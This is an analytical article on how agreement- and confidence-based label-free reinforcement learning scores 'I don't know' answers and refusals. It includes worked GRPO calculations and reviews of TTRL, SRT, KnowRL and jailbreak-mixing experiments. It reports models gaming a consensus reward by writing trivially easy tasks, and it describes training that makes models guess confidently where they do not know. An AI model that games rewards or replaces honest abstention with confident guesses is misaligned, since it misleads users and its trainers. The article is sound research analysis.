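# How agreement-based training rewards suppress "I don't know" answers in language models

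## Training without correct answers, and the kinds of "I don't know"

Label-free training improves a language model without using correct answers from outside the model. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model answers each question several times, and the reward depends only on how well those responses agree with one another or how certain the model was while producing them. Researchers took up such rewards widely in 2025, mostly for mathematics problems, and often got results close to those of training on known answers. Mathematics problems in test sets have answers, but many questions that people ask a language model have none, or none that the model knows. On those questions the model can guess or say "I don't know", and training favours whichever earns more reward.

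Suppose we ask a model 16 times what year the first stationmaster at Llanbrynmair, a village in mid-Wales, retired. Each complete response is a *rollout*. Six rollouts give 1887, three give 1891, two give 1874, and five say "I don't know". If the fact wasn't in the model's training data, those five are the only accurate responses, and 1887 is at best a shared guess. A reward for agreement still goes to the six rollouts that gave 1887.

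Researchers want to train models without correct answers because those answers can be hard or expensive to get. The ordinary method for reasoning models uses a gold-label reward, in which a program compares the final answer with a known correct one and rewards a match. This requires someone to supply the correct answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this the supervision bottleneck and point out that reliable labels become harder to get as models reach or pass human experts in a field. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, argue that superhuman models will have to train on problems whose solutions no human knows. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, wanted a way to learn from the questions users type into deployed models without paying anyone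 to answer them.

These motives all lead towards using questions that nobody has checked. A question in a labelled mathematics set has an answer, because somebody had to write one down to include it. A user's question may rest on a false premise or leave out a needed fact, and the label-free procedure has no step that checks for these problems.

### The training loop

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, fit the agreement reward into a dozen or so lines of code, and Shafayat and colleagues published nearly the same loop at about the same time. One round goes like this:

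1. The model produces a group of rollouts for each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 per prompt for the vote and trained on 32 of them; Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 and used them for both.
2. A parser reads a final answer out of each rollout. In mathematics it usually looks for a box that the model has put around its result.
3. The program counts the answers and treats the most common one as correct. This is the pseudo-label. A rollout that matches it earns 1, and any other rollout earns 0.
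4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the better-paid rollouts become more likely and the others less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

In the second step, whether "I don't know" counts as a vote can depend on a parsing rule that someone wrote with algebra in mind. A parser that looks for a boxed number finds no answer in the phrase, while a more permissive one may record it as an answer like any other. Shafayat and colleagues count votes only from rollouts with a readable answer, and they discard a prompt if none of its rollouts has one.

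This literature also uses the word "majority" loosely. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, note that the rule is really plurality, since the most frequent answer wins even when most rollouts disagree with it. The year 1887 wins with 6 of 16 votes, a share of 0.375. Votes can be this scattered in mathematics too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 32 rollouts for each of 83 competition problems. Some groups were nearly unanimous, while others were so fragmented that a fresh sample might produce a different winner.

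For the fourth step most of these researchers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model. It compares each rollout with its own group. If a prompt has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

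A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Some variants leave out the division, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

If the program keeps the abstentions in the stationmaster group with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each rollout that gave 1887 gets an advantage of +1.29, while the five abstentions and the five minority guesses each get −0.77. An abstention loses probability here if it earns less than the group average, even if it isn't wrong.

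### The methods of 2025 and what followed

Training a model on its own majority answers predates this loop. Shafayat and colleagues describe earlier work that fine-tuned models directly on these answers, usually for one or a few rounds. In April and May 2025, several groups began using majority answers as the training signal in reinforcement learning, recomputing them at every step with the current model.

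He et al. sort the resulting methods into two families. An agreement reward, which they call "ensemble-based", gives a rollout a higher score for reaching the same conclusion as other rollouts for the same prompt. A certainty reward increases with the model's confidence, as measured by the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the word-pieces it produces one at a time.

Three of the best-known methods reward agreement. TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, April 2025) is the loop above, which Zuo and colleagues ran directly on test questions without using the answers. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school competition. EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization, April 2025), from Zhang and colleagues, groups a prompt's rollouts by meaning and rewards each one by the fraction of rollouts that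 share its meaning, so less common answers also get some reward. It skips prompts whose answers vary very widely or hardly at all. Like TTRL, SRT (Self-Rewarded Training, May 2025) uses the majority vote, but Shafayat and colleagues ran it long enough to see it fail. On one large problem set, accuracy at first rose about as fast as under gold-label training, peaked after some 400 to 600 steps, and then fell. The collapsed model gave almost the same final answer to every question.

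The other two reward certainty. RENT (Reinforcement Learning via Entropy Minimization), introduced in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, May 2025), rewards low entropy, meaning that the model's probabilities at each token concentrate on few options. Intuitor (Zhao and colleagues, May 2025) rewards "self-certainty", a measure of how far those probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. Neither reward requires extracting an answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues see this as an advantage over voting, which they consider unusable on long free-form responses.

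These methods did well on accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with Intuitor scored 61.2% on the MATH500 problem set, compared with 63.6% when trained with gold labels. But the reasoning benchmarks in these papers consist of questions with a reference answer, and they score an abstention the same as an error. A model could replace every "I don't know" with a guess and its accuracy would stay the same or rise, so the headline results of 2025 provide almost no information about abstention.

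By late 2026 many variants had appeared, and a good number of them were meant to make the vote more trustworthy. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) includes one of these, RESTRAIN, in its literature review. RESTRAIN gives the candidate labels soft weights and penalises low-confidence responses. The same review warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak.

Researchers had also learned more about why the vote works. He et al. argue that both families of reward make the model more likely to give the answers it already favoured, right or wrong, and they found the same rise and fall across methods. Wang et al. separate two ways a vote can mislead. The sample may be unlucky, which more rollouts will fix, or the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong, which no number of rollouts will reveal without outside information.

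Majority-vote training often performs about as well as training on gold labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the combined effect of the prompts in a batch. All prompts share one set of parameters, and at practical batch sizes a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. Wrong labels on different mathematics problems push the parameters in unrelated directions, so their effects mostly cancel. Errors that favour the same kind of response on every prompt don't cancel. This could matter for abstention, because "I don't know" is the same sentence each time, whereas wrong answers such as years differ from question to question. If the vote goes against "I don't know" on most prompts, the effects should add up. This extrapolates from experiments on mathematics, but it gives a reason to expect abstentions to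 fare differently from ordinary minority answers.

### Five responses that pass for refusals

Measuring what training does to "I don't know" answers requires deciding what counts as one. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer and traces it to three sources: the query, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values. Under that definition, a model abstains both when it doesn't know a date and when it refuses to help a burglar. Studying the effects of label-free training requires separating these cases, so a narrower definition that covers only ignorance and questions without an answer is more useful. The *Casino Royale* question and the lock-picking request in the table come from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026).

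| Response | Example | When it is the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention from ignorance | "When did the first stationmaster at Llanbrynmair retire?" "I don't know." | An answer exists and the model doesn't have it. |
| Abstention because the question is unanswerable | "Anna is older than Ben. How old is Ben?" "The question doesn't give enough information." | No answer follows from the facts, whoever is answering. |
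| Request for clarification | "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2006 one?" | The question has several readings and the user can reply. |
| Hedged answer | The stationmaster again: "Possibly 1887, but I'm not sure." | The model has some real evidence, and a best guess with honest doubt helps the user. |
| Safety refusal | "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door." "I can't help with that." | Fulfilling the request would do harm. |

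The first two rows differ in the reason for abstaining. A model with more knowledge could answer the stationmaster question, but no model could work out Ben's age. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) centers on this distinction. It notes that earlier benchmarks classify each question the same way for every model, even though the reason a particular model can't answer may be specific to that model. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) also separates unanswerable questions that break a formal rule, such as a division by zero, from those that could have an answer, but not one that the available evidence settles.

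A model can't always distinguish a question it lacks the knowledge to answer from one that has no answer. Itai and colleagues ask who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist, and classify the question under limits of knowledge. It could equally be classified as unanswerable, since its premise is false. A model may have little basis for telling a nonexistent novel from one missing from its training data, and "I don't know of a novel by that name" is an honest response in both cases.

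When a question is ambiguous because it could refer to two films, the model can respond well by asking which one the user means or by giving the year for each. Giving both years is a hedged answer in the wide sense, because it offers more than one candidate. Nobody replies during training, so if the model asks for clarification, the rollout ends with no answer to extract.

Hedged answers are the hardest to score. Wen and colleagues call a response like "I can't answer that, but it might be 1887" a partial abstention. Under the judging rule of *TRAPSBench* (2026), a response that hedges but still commits to an answer counts as an answer. Under the judge prompt of *AbstentionBench* (2025), expressions of high uncertainty can count as abstaining, and an answer is excluded only if it lacks sufficient caveats. The same response could therefore raise a model's abstention rate on *AbstentionBench*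 and lower it on *TRAPSBench*.

Safety refusals are easy to confuse with abstentions because the wording overlaps. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as similar on the surface but different in their grounds, which are epistemic for abstentions and normative for safety refusals. If the share of responses containing "I can't" falls after training, the model may be abstaining less or refusing fewer harmful requests, and the responses have to be sorted to find out which.

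### The usual argument

According to the usual argument, label-free rewards suppress abstention in two ways. Abstentions seldom earn an agreement reward because they rarely form a majority. They also earn little from a certainty reward, because a model abstains when it is unsure and its abstentions therefore have high entropy.

Both parts are conditional and need testing. The stationmaster example already casts doubt on the first. If one of the six rollouts that answered 1887 had abstained instead, "I don't know" would have won by six votes to five, provided that the parser counted it as an answer, and training would have made every guess less likely. Even with the original votes, EMPO's graded reward favours the abstentions if its filter keeps the prompt, because they receive 0.31, their share of the group, while the average reward is 0.29. The second part conflates uncertainty about the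 fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model may have no idea of the year and still predict each word of "I don't know" with near certainty, and RENT and Intuitor compute their rewards from the probabilities of the words.

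## How a majority vote scores an abstention

Whether abstentions lose a vote depends on how many rollouts give each answer, and an example with 16 rollouts shows how that count affects the model's training. Suppose the question is what year the post office at Llanbrynmair got its first telephone. Five rollouts answer "1912", four answer "I don't know", and the other seven each name a different year. None of these years is correct.

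With five votes to four, "1912" becomes the pseudo-label. Its five rollouts earn 1 and the other eleven earn 0. When a fraction $f$ of a group earns 1 and the rest earns 0, the mean reward is $f$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so the group-relative advantage takes only two values:

$$A_{\text{win}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad A_{\text{lose}} = -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

*What If Consensus Lies?* gives the formula for the winning rollouts, and the formula for the losing ones can be derived the same way. Here $f$ is 5/16, so each "1912" rollout gets +1.48 and every other rollout, including abstentions, gets −0.67.

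Four rollouts agreed on "I don't know" and only one rollout gave each of the stray years, yet all eleven get the same advantage. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the majority vote for this, because the vote reduces a distribution of answers to one winner and discards the rest. Its theorem shows only that voting can't add information about which responses deserve reward, but this example shows that voting also discards the difference between an answer given four times and one given once.

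Although abstentions and stray years receive the same advantage, the update can affect them differently. If the model had one adjustable score for each possible answer, this update would lower the score of "I don't know" four times as much as that of any stray year, because four rollouts contribute to it. GRPO in its usual form also averages the update over the tokens of a response, so the −0.67 has a larger effect on each token of a five-word abstention than on each token of a long derivation that ends in a wrong year. A model that reasons at length before abstaining would avoid most of this extra per-token penalty.

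A gold-label reward would give the same 16 rollouts 0 each, because none of them is correct. Every advantage would then be zero, and the prompt would not change the model. The split vote instead trains the model against abstaining, even though abstaining was the best response in the group.

Gold labels penalise abstention once a single rollout is right. If one of the stray guesses had been the true year, it would get +3.87 and the other fifteen rollouts −0.26 each. With five correct rollouts, the abstentions would get −0.67, the same as under the vote. One correct answer in 16 may be luck, so gold labels can also penalise an honest "I don't know". But their penalty grows with the share of correct rollouts, and it is zero when none are correct. A vote always picks a winner, so it gives non-zero scores unless all the rollouts agree, even if all 16 answers differ. The listing that Zuo and colleagues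 published for TTRL uses Python's standard counter, which settles a tie in favour of the answer that came first in the list, and that arbitrary guess would get +3.87.

Zuo and colleagues use the term "lucky hit" to explain why wrong pseudo-labels do so little harm in mathematics. A wrong answer that differs from the wrong pseudo-label still earns 0, as it would under gold labels. On the AIME 2024 problems, the vote initially found the right answer only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. In the telephone example, 11 of the 16 rewards are correct, but all 16 advantages are wrong, because gold labels would have made every advantage zero and the vote makes none of them zero. Since the model learns from advantages, training can steadily push against abstention even when most rewards are correct.

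*What If Consensus Lies?* warns that weak majorities get the largest push, so it withholds the positive reward when a vote is as split as this one. The warning holds for each winning rollout, but the total push across all winners is largest when exactly half the group wins. That total is 7.4 with five winners out of 16 and 8 with eight. A losing abstention is penalized more as the winning answer gains votes, from −0.26 when that answer has one vote to −1.73 when it has twelve.

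### What the program counts as an answer

Now suppose six rollouts abstain, five still answer "1912", and five name other years. If all six abstentions read "I don't know" and the program counts the phrase as an answer, it wins the vote. Each abstention gets +1.29, each guess gets −0.77, and training makes the model more likely to abstain on this question.

Abstentions can lose the vote even when they outnumber any guess, because small differences in wording split them. Suppose two of the six say "I don't know", two say "unknown", and two say "there is no record of this". A program that compares strings counts these as three answers with two votes each, so "1912" wins with five. Training then lowers the probability of all six abstentions.

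If answer extraction finds no answer in an abstention and drops it from the vote, the number of abstentions doesn't affect the pseudo-label. Twelve rollouts could abstain and two could say "1912", and the pseudo-label would still be "1912". The table assumes that the dropped abstentions stay in the group with a reward of 0.

| Group of 16 rollouts | Winner | Advantage of "1912" | Advantage of each abstention |
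|---|---|---|---|
| 5 "1912", 4 identical abstentions, 7 other years | "1912" | +1.48 | −0.67 |
| 5 "1912", 6 identical abstentions, 5 other years | "I don't know" | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 5 "1912", 6 abstentions in three wordings, 5 other years, string matching | "1912" | +1.48 | −0.67 |
| 2 "1912", 12 abstentions that the extractor discards, 2 other years | "1912" | +2.65 | −0.38 |

A program might instead drop the discarded abstentions from the group before it computes the advantages. They would then get no advantage of their own, but they could still become less likely, because raising the probability of "1912" lowers the total probability of all other responses.

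Under the TTRL listing, abstentions could also be counted together as a single answer. The function counts whatever the extractor returns, without filtering out missing answers, but the listing doesn't show what the extractor returns for a response without a readable answer. If it returns the same empty value each time, all such responses count as votes for the same answer. These would include abstentions in any wording and responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. If the empty value won the vote, the model would be rewarded equally for admitting ignorance and for failing to finish.

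SRT counts only readable answers, which removes the accidental block and places unreadable abstentions in the table's last row. In their analysis, He et al. define an answer as whatever the model puts inside a box, so a boxed "unknown" counts as an answer but an abstention in plain prose does not.

The released code probably handles a boxed abstention less well than a boxed number. According to one user's notes on the code from Zuo and colleagues, it extracts the boxed answers, then uses numerical, symbolic and typesetting comparisons to group and count those that are mathematically equivalent. These rules can merge 0.5 with 1/2 but have no evident way to merge "unknown" with "cannot be determined", so boxed abstentions with different wording would likely be counted separately. Zuo and colleagues made the method easy to reuse, with one setting that turns on the vote in a common training library.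 Anyone who applies it to ordinary factual questions will be using rules meant for mathematics unless they replace them.

These problems did not affect the original experiments, which used mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. He et al. acknowledge that many general tasks lack suitable criteria for voting. EMPO groups rollouts by meaning, so it should merge the three wordings in the table if its grouping model recognises them as equivalent.

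### When an abstention wins

The variants differ in three quantities. Let $q$ be the probability that a rollout abstains. Let $m$ be the largest fraction of abstentions that the program counts as the same answer, so that $m = 1$ when it merges all wordings and $m = 0$ when it discards them. Let $s$ be the share of the most popular guess among the rollouts that do guess. The leading form of abstention then has an expected vote share of $qm$ and the leading guess has $(1-q)s$. Abstention is ahead when

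$$qm > (1-q)s, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{s}{m+s}$$

To win the vote, an abstention therefore needs enough initial probability, an extractor that merges its different wordings, and guesses that disagree with one another. In the opening example, five of the twelve guesses agree, so $s$ is 0.42 and abstention needs a probability above 0.29. It loses because its probability is only 0.25. With six identical abstentions and five of ten guesses in agreement, the threshold is 0.33 and abstention wins with 0.375. Splitting those six abstentions across three wordings raises the threshold to 0.60. Discarding them raises it to 1, so abstention cannot win.

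The usual argument focuses on the model's low initial probability of abstaining, which prompts probably reduce further when they require a boxed answer. But the probability needed to win the vote can be quite small, because guesses tend to scatter most where the model knows least. On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most frequent answer made up, on average, only 16.6% of its predictions. Taking that average as $s$, with all wordings of an abstention merged, the threshold is about 14%, so ten abstentions in 64 rollouts would typically beat the leading guess. If the abstentions were divided evenly among three wordings and counted separately, the threshold would rise to 33%. On hard questions, the extraction rule can therefore matter more than the low initial probability of abstaining.

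He et al. found even smaller winning shares when they sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of four MATH-500 problems. Near the start of training, the leading answers had between 6.6% and 15.1% of the votes. If 16% of the rollouts for each problem had abstained in the same words, the abstention would have won all four votes.

Wrong guesses don't always scatter. When a model can't recall a date, its guesses may still cluster on one year because that year appears often in similar texts. A common misconception can also account for most of the guesses on a question the model always gets wrong. In both cases $s$ is high, so abstention must be common to win the vote.

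The answer format also sets a minimum for $s$. With four options, the leading guess always has at least a quarter of the guesses, so abstention needs a probability above 0.20 even when the model chooses at random. A multiple-choice extractor may also have no option that means "I don't know". A lower sampling temperature should make the guesses agree more often, because sampling is less random. Zuo and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and 0.6 for most others.

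Abstentions have one advantage over guesses in a majority vote, because a model can word them identically every time. Safety refusals that use a stock phrase have the same advantage. Whether it is enough depends on the program that extracts the answers, so a developer can change the outcome of a vote by editing a few lines of that program without changing the model.

### What repeated voting does to the shares

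One vote moves the model only a little. To see where many votes lead, He and colleagues begin with an objective common in this kind of training: maximise the expected reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model. A large $\beta$ makes movement costly. They then ask where the model would end up if training held one vote's reward fixed and took the current model as the reference. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and an abstention that lost the vote has probability $a$, the new values are

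$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}, \qquad a' = \frac{a}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

In plainer terms, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and all the losing answers shrink by a common factor to make room. With $\beta = 1$ and the shares from the opening example, repeated votes give these results:

| Completed rounds | "1912" | "I don't know" | All other years |
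|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The model now gives "1912" in nine out of ten responses, up from about a third, without having learned anything about the telephone. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle, in which a popular false answer is rewarded and its vote share increases each round. The formula treats abstentions like any other answer, so a winning abstention becomes more likely just as fast. If the six identical abstentions win and keep winning, the probability of abstaining rises from 0.375 to 0.62 and then 0.82. That is a good result for the telephone question but a bad one for a question the model could have answered with some effort.

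Smaller values of $\beta$ make the change far more abrupt. At $\beta = 0.1$, a single full round would cut the abstention's probability from 0.25 to about 0.00004. But training normally makes one small update per vote, which covers only part of the distance to $p'$.

Theorem 1 in He and colleagues assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its probability rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the probability converges to 1 and the remaining error shrinks geometrically at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$. In the limit, the model gives only the first majority answer, and every other answer, including an abstention that lost the first vote, has a probability of zero.

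A probability can keep rising without converging to 1. For example, the probability of "1912" could go from 0.31 to 0.41, 0.45 and 0.48, covering half the remaining distance to 0.5 each time. It would never pass 0.5, and "I don't know" could keep a share of about 0.18. The proof in the appendix makes a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to $p'$, which is enough for convergence to 1. The stated rate, though, is exact only in the limit and only if every update covers the whole distance. With $\beta = 1$, full updates eventually multiply the combined probability of the losing answers by 0.37 per round, while updates that cover a tenth of the distance multiply it by 0.94.

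The proof also contains an inequality that fails in the early rounds. In the telephone example, it implies that the losing answers' combined share is at most 0.25 after one full round, but He and colleagues' formula gives 0.45. The losing share shrinks most slowly in the first round, so a factor of 0.65 per round is a valid bound for this example. Abstention therefore still disappears under the theorem's assumptions, but later than the stated rate suggests.

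The choice of reference model matters more than the error in the proof. The shares keep compounding because each round uses the latest model as its reference. If training kept the original model as the reference and the same answer kept winning, the optimum would stay where the first round put it, with "1912" at 0.55 and abstention at 0.16 for $\beta = 1$. A strong enough penalty could preserve some abstention. But He and colleagues varied this penalty along with three other settings, and nearly all the configurations eventually lost accuracy, so it doesn't appear to be a dependable safeguard.

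To test the theorem directly, they trained on each of the four MATH-500 problems separately for 50 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. As predicted, the winning answer never changed, and its share of the votes rose at each of the first ten steps, which they report individually. The winner with the smallest initial share went from 6.6% of the votes to 18.5% by step 10 and 99% by the end. In a separate run, they kept the votes from a single round of eight rollouts per prompt and made 1,024 updates towards them. The model came to agree with those votes completely, but its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

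That test makes the assumption of a stable majority look safer than it is, because chance has almost no effect on a vote over 1,024 rollouts. Suppose the model's true probabilities are 0.31 for "1912" and 0.25 for "I don't know". In a fresh sample of 16 rollouts, abstentions would outnumber "1912" about 31% of the time. With 64 rollouts, the number that Zuo and colleagues used for voting, this would happen about 23% of the time, and with 1,024 it would happen well under 1% of the time. For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that the less likely answer wins the vote. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rollouts, but slowly when the two answers are close in probability.

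He and colleagues argue that the majority answer stays the same because its probability keeps rising. This assumes that the same answer keeps winning, which small samples don't ensure. When updates are small, the result depends on many votes, and the more probable answer will usually prevail. When updates are large, a single vote that "I don't know" wins by chance could give it a lead that later votes extend.

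Training on other prompts can also change which answer wins. The theorem considers one prompt in isolation, but Wilson and colleagues found that in ordinary training, most of the change in a prompt's output comes from the other prompts in the batch. If "I don't know" loses on most of those prompts, its probability may fall even on a prompt where it leads. In the group with six identical abstentions, abstaining has a probability of 0.375, and half of the remaining responses say "1912". If training on other prompts lowers the probability of abstaining below one third, "1912" becomes the more likely winner, and this prompt's own votes will then also tend to make abstaining less likely.

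## Cases in which refusals win the vote

Instruction-tuned models already refuse many harmful requests, so these requests can be used to test what a majority vote does when refusals are common from the start. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition, and mixed in six jailbreaks for every ten problems. Jailbreaks are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. They trained five small instruction-tuned models for 250 steps, with 64 votes per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then used the model LlamaGuard3-8B to classify responses to jailbreaks held out from training as safe or unsafe.

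The table gives the percentage of held-out jailbreaks that drew a harmful response, before and after training. Each column covers a separate set of jailbreaks, and the Llama Artifacts set was tuned against Llama-8B.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
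| Llama-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

The rate fell in 13 of the 15 runs and rose in one, from 82% to 94%. When Khattar and colleagues trained the same models on mathematics alone, most rates moved by no more than a few points, so the harmful requests in the training data probably caused the large falls. Llama-3B's rate on WildJailbreak is an exception. It fell from 35% to 5% with mathematics alone, further than it fell with the jailbreaks mixed in.

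The smaller changes in the table may be noise. The untrained Llama-1B responded harmfully to 20% of the WildJailbreak prompts in one set of measurements and 6% in another. The untrained Qwen-1.5B responded harmfully to 76% and 82% of the Llama Artifacts prompts, so its 12-point rise is only twice the gap between those measurements. The falls of 34 points or more in the Qwen models are much less likely to be noise.

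A model that produces nonsense also gets a perfect safety score, because its responses are harmless even though they aren't refusals. This matters for the Llama models, some of which nearly stopped solving mathematics problems. Training on AMC alone raised Llama-1B's accuracy from 6.2% to 10.8%, but with WildJailbreak or Llama Artifacts prompts mixed in, it ended at 1.2%. Llama-8B ended at 14.0% with mathematics alone and 0.0% with Llama Artifacts mixed in. Eight of the nine Llama runs with jailbreak prompts ended below the model's original accuracy. The Qwen models still improved, but by less. Qwen-1.5B went from 24.0% to 37.7% without jailbreak prompts and to between 32.3% and 36.0% with them. Khattar and colleagues ran the mixed training for 350 steps so that each model saw about as many mathematics problems as in the training on mathematics alone.

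The jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 14.0 points across all 15 runs. In the training logs, models reused the same phrases on unrelated problems. Llama-1B often wrote that a problem was "a classic problem, and the answer is 0". These are stock answers rather than refusals, so the logs don't show refusals spreading to the mathematics.

### How a minority of refusals can win

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour is dominant on the added prompts. The result for Qwen-0.5B on Llama Artifacts seems to contradict this, because the model responded harmfully to 74% of the prompts before training and to none afterwards. The answer extraction they describe could explain the change. The program treated the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, such as "cannot comply", while harmful responses end in many different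 ways. The program would therefore have counted most refusals as one answer and split the harmful responses among many.

If 17 of 64 rollouts refuse and 47 comply, the refusals win as long as they all yield the same label and no more than 16 of the harmful responses share one. This is the same condition given earlier for abstentions to win against guesses. Qwen-1.5B started with a harmful rate of 82%, or about 12 refusals in 64, which would lose if 13 of the 52 harmful responses shared a label. A slightly lower refusal rate could explain why one model became safer on this set and the other more harmful, although two runs are too few to establish this.

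However, the 74% is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show how the rollouts split on any single prompt. The model may have complied in nearly every rollout for most prompts and refused in nearly every rollout for the rest. If so, refusals lost most of the votes, and the change must have spread from the prompts where they won. Counts of the extracted labels for each prompt would distinguish these explanations.

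Khattar and colleagues tested whether the reward for refusals matters by setting all rewards to zero whenever the winning answer wasn't a number, so a winning refusal had no effect on training. With JailbreakV-28k prompts, Qwen-0.5B then no longer became safer or lost accuracy in mathematics. The experiment covers one model and one set of jailbreaks, but it is good evidence that non-numeric winners had caused both changes.

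They also tried an extractor that returned an empty value whenever a response contained no number. In preliminary runs this sometimes strengthened the shift towards safety, though not consistently across models and jailbreak sets. The extractor would tend to favour refusals because few of them contain numbers, while harmful instructions often come as numbered steps. Any harmful response without a number would still get the same label as a refusal.

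The opposite can also happen. When the researchers replaced the jailbreaks with 50 harmless instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, the rate of harmful responses to JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, including from 4% to 20% in Llama-3B and from 9% to 22% in Llama-1B. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to the training rewarding the models for following instructions, which led them to follow harmful ones more often too. If abstention behaves the same way, training on mostly answerable questions could make a model answer more of the questions it should decline.

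### Voting on whether a task is feasible

In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, refusals competed with anything else the model might write. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, restricted the vote to two labels, "feasible" and "infeasible", so an admission of incapacity can win outright because different wordings can't split its votes. But the admission also no longer competes against scattered guesses, so it needs more than half the votes.

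Kale and Dhami prompt a model to invent tasks that it can or can't do. The model then gives $k = 8$ separate verdicts on whether each task is feasible. The reward is the fraction of verdicts that agree with the majority, so it runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Each iteration includes a round of feasible tasks and a round of infeasible ones, and they ran 30 iterations on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The method involves some outside checking, because people verified the 100 tasks used as starting examples.

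Kale and Dhami tested the models on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They measured F1, which combines precision (how many of the flagged questions are really unanswerable) with recall (how many of the unanswerable questions the model flags). Llama's score rose 7.0 points, from 56.1 to 63.1, and Qwen's rose 6.1 points, from 62.2 to 68.3. The gain of up to 12% that Kale and Dhami advertise is relative to the starting score.

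It's hard to tell from these scores whether the models got better at recognising unanswerable questions. Yin and colleagues treat unanswerable questions as the positive class. If Kale and Dhami did the same, a model that called all 1,000 questions unanswerable would have a precision of 50, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 66.7. That is higher than the trained Llama's score and 1.6 points below the trained Qwen's. A model that flagged questions at random could reproduce Llama's whole improvement by flagging 86% of them instead of 64%. Separate figures for precision and recall would help show whether the trained models got better at telling the questions apart or just flagged more of them.

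The only baseline was the untrained model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the vote as a comparison with, for example, training on the same tasks with random rewards could. A second score, for how consistently a model's verdicts match the tasks it invents, rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen. But the training rewarded something close to this consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong about its own limits.

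The published settings list a temperature of 0 for the verdicts, at which a model always picks its most probable token. Eight verdicts on the same task should then be almost identical, so nearly every task should earn the full reward and the model would have very little to learn from. Either the setting in the table is a mistake or the reward varied much less than the description suggests. Kale and Dhami also pair each reward with the invented task. Taken literally, this trains the model to write tasks on which its verdicts agree, and it reinforces the verdict "infeasible" only indirectly.

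A model can exploit such a reward by choosing easy cases. In spot checks, Kale and Dhami found that models wrote tasks that were far too simple or needlessly complex, with keywords that made agreement more likely. A text-only model that writes a task asking for an image will probably get a unanimous vote of "infeasible". The researchers therefore removed tasks that contained words such as "image" or "video", along with near-duplicates and badly formed text. That they needed these filters shows that a model can win a unanimous vote by saying it can't do a task, and can earn the reward without learning anything about the limits of its knowledge.

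### One answer for every prompt

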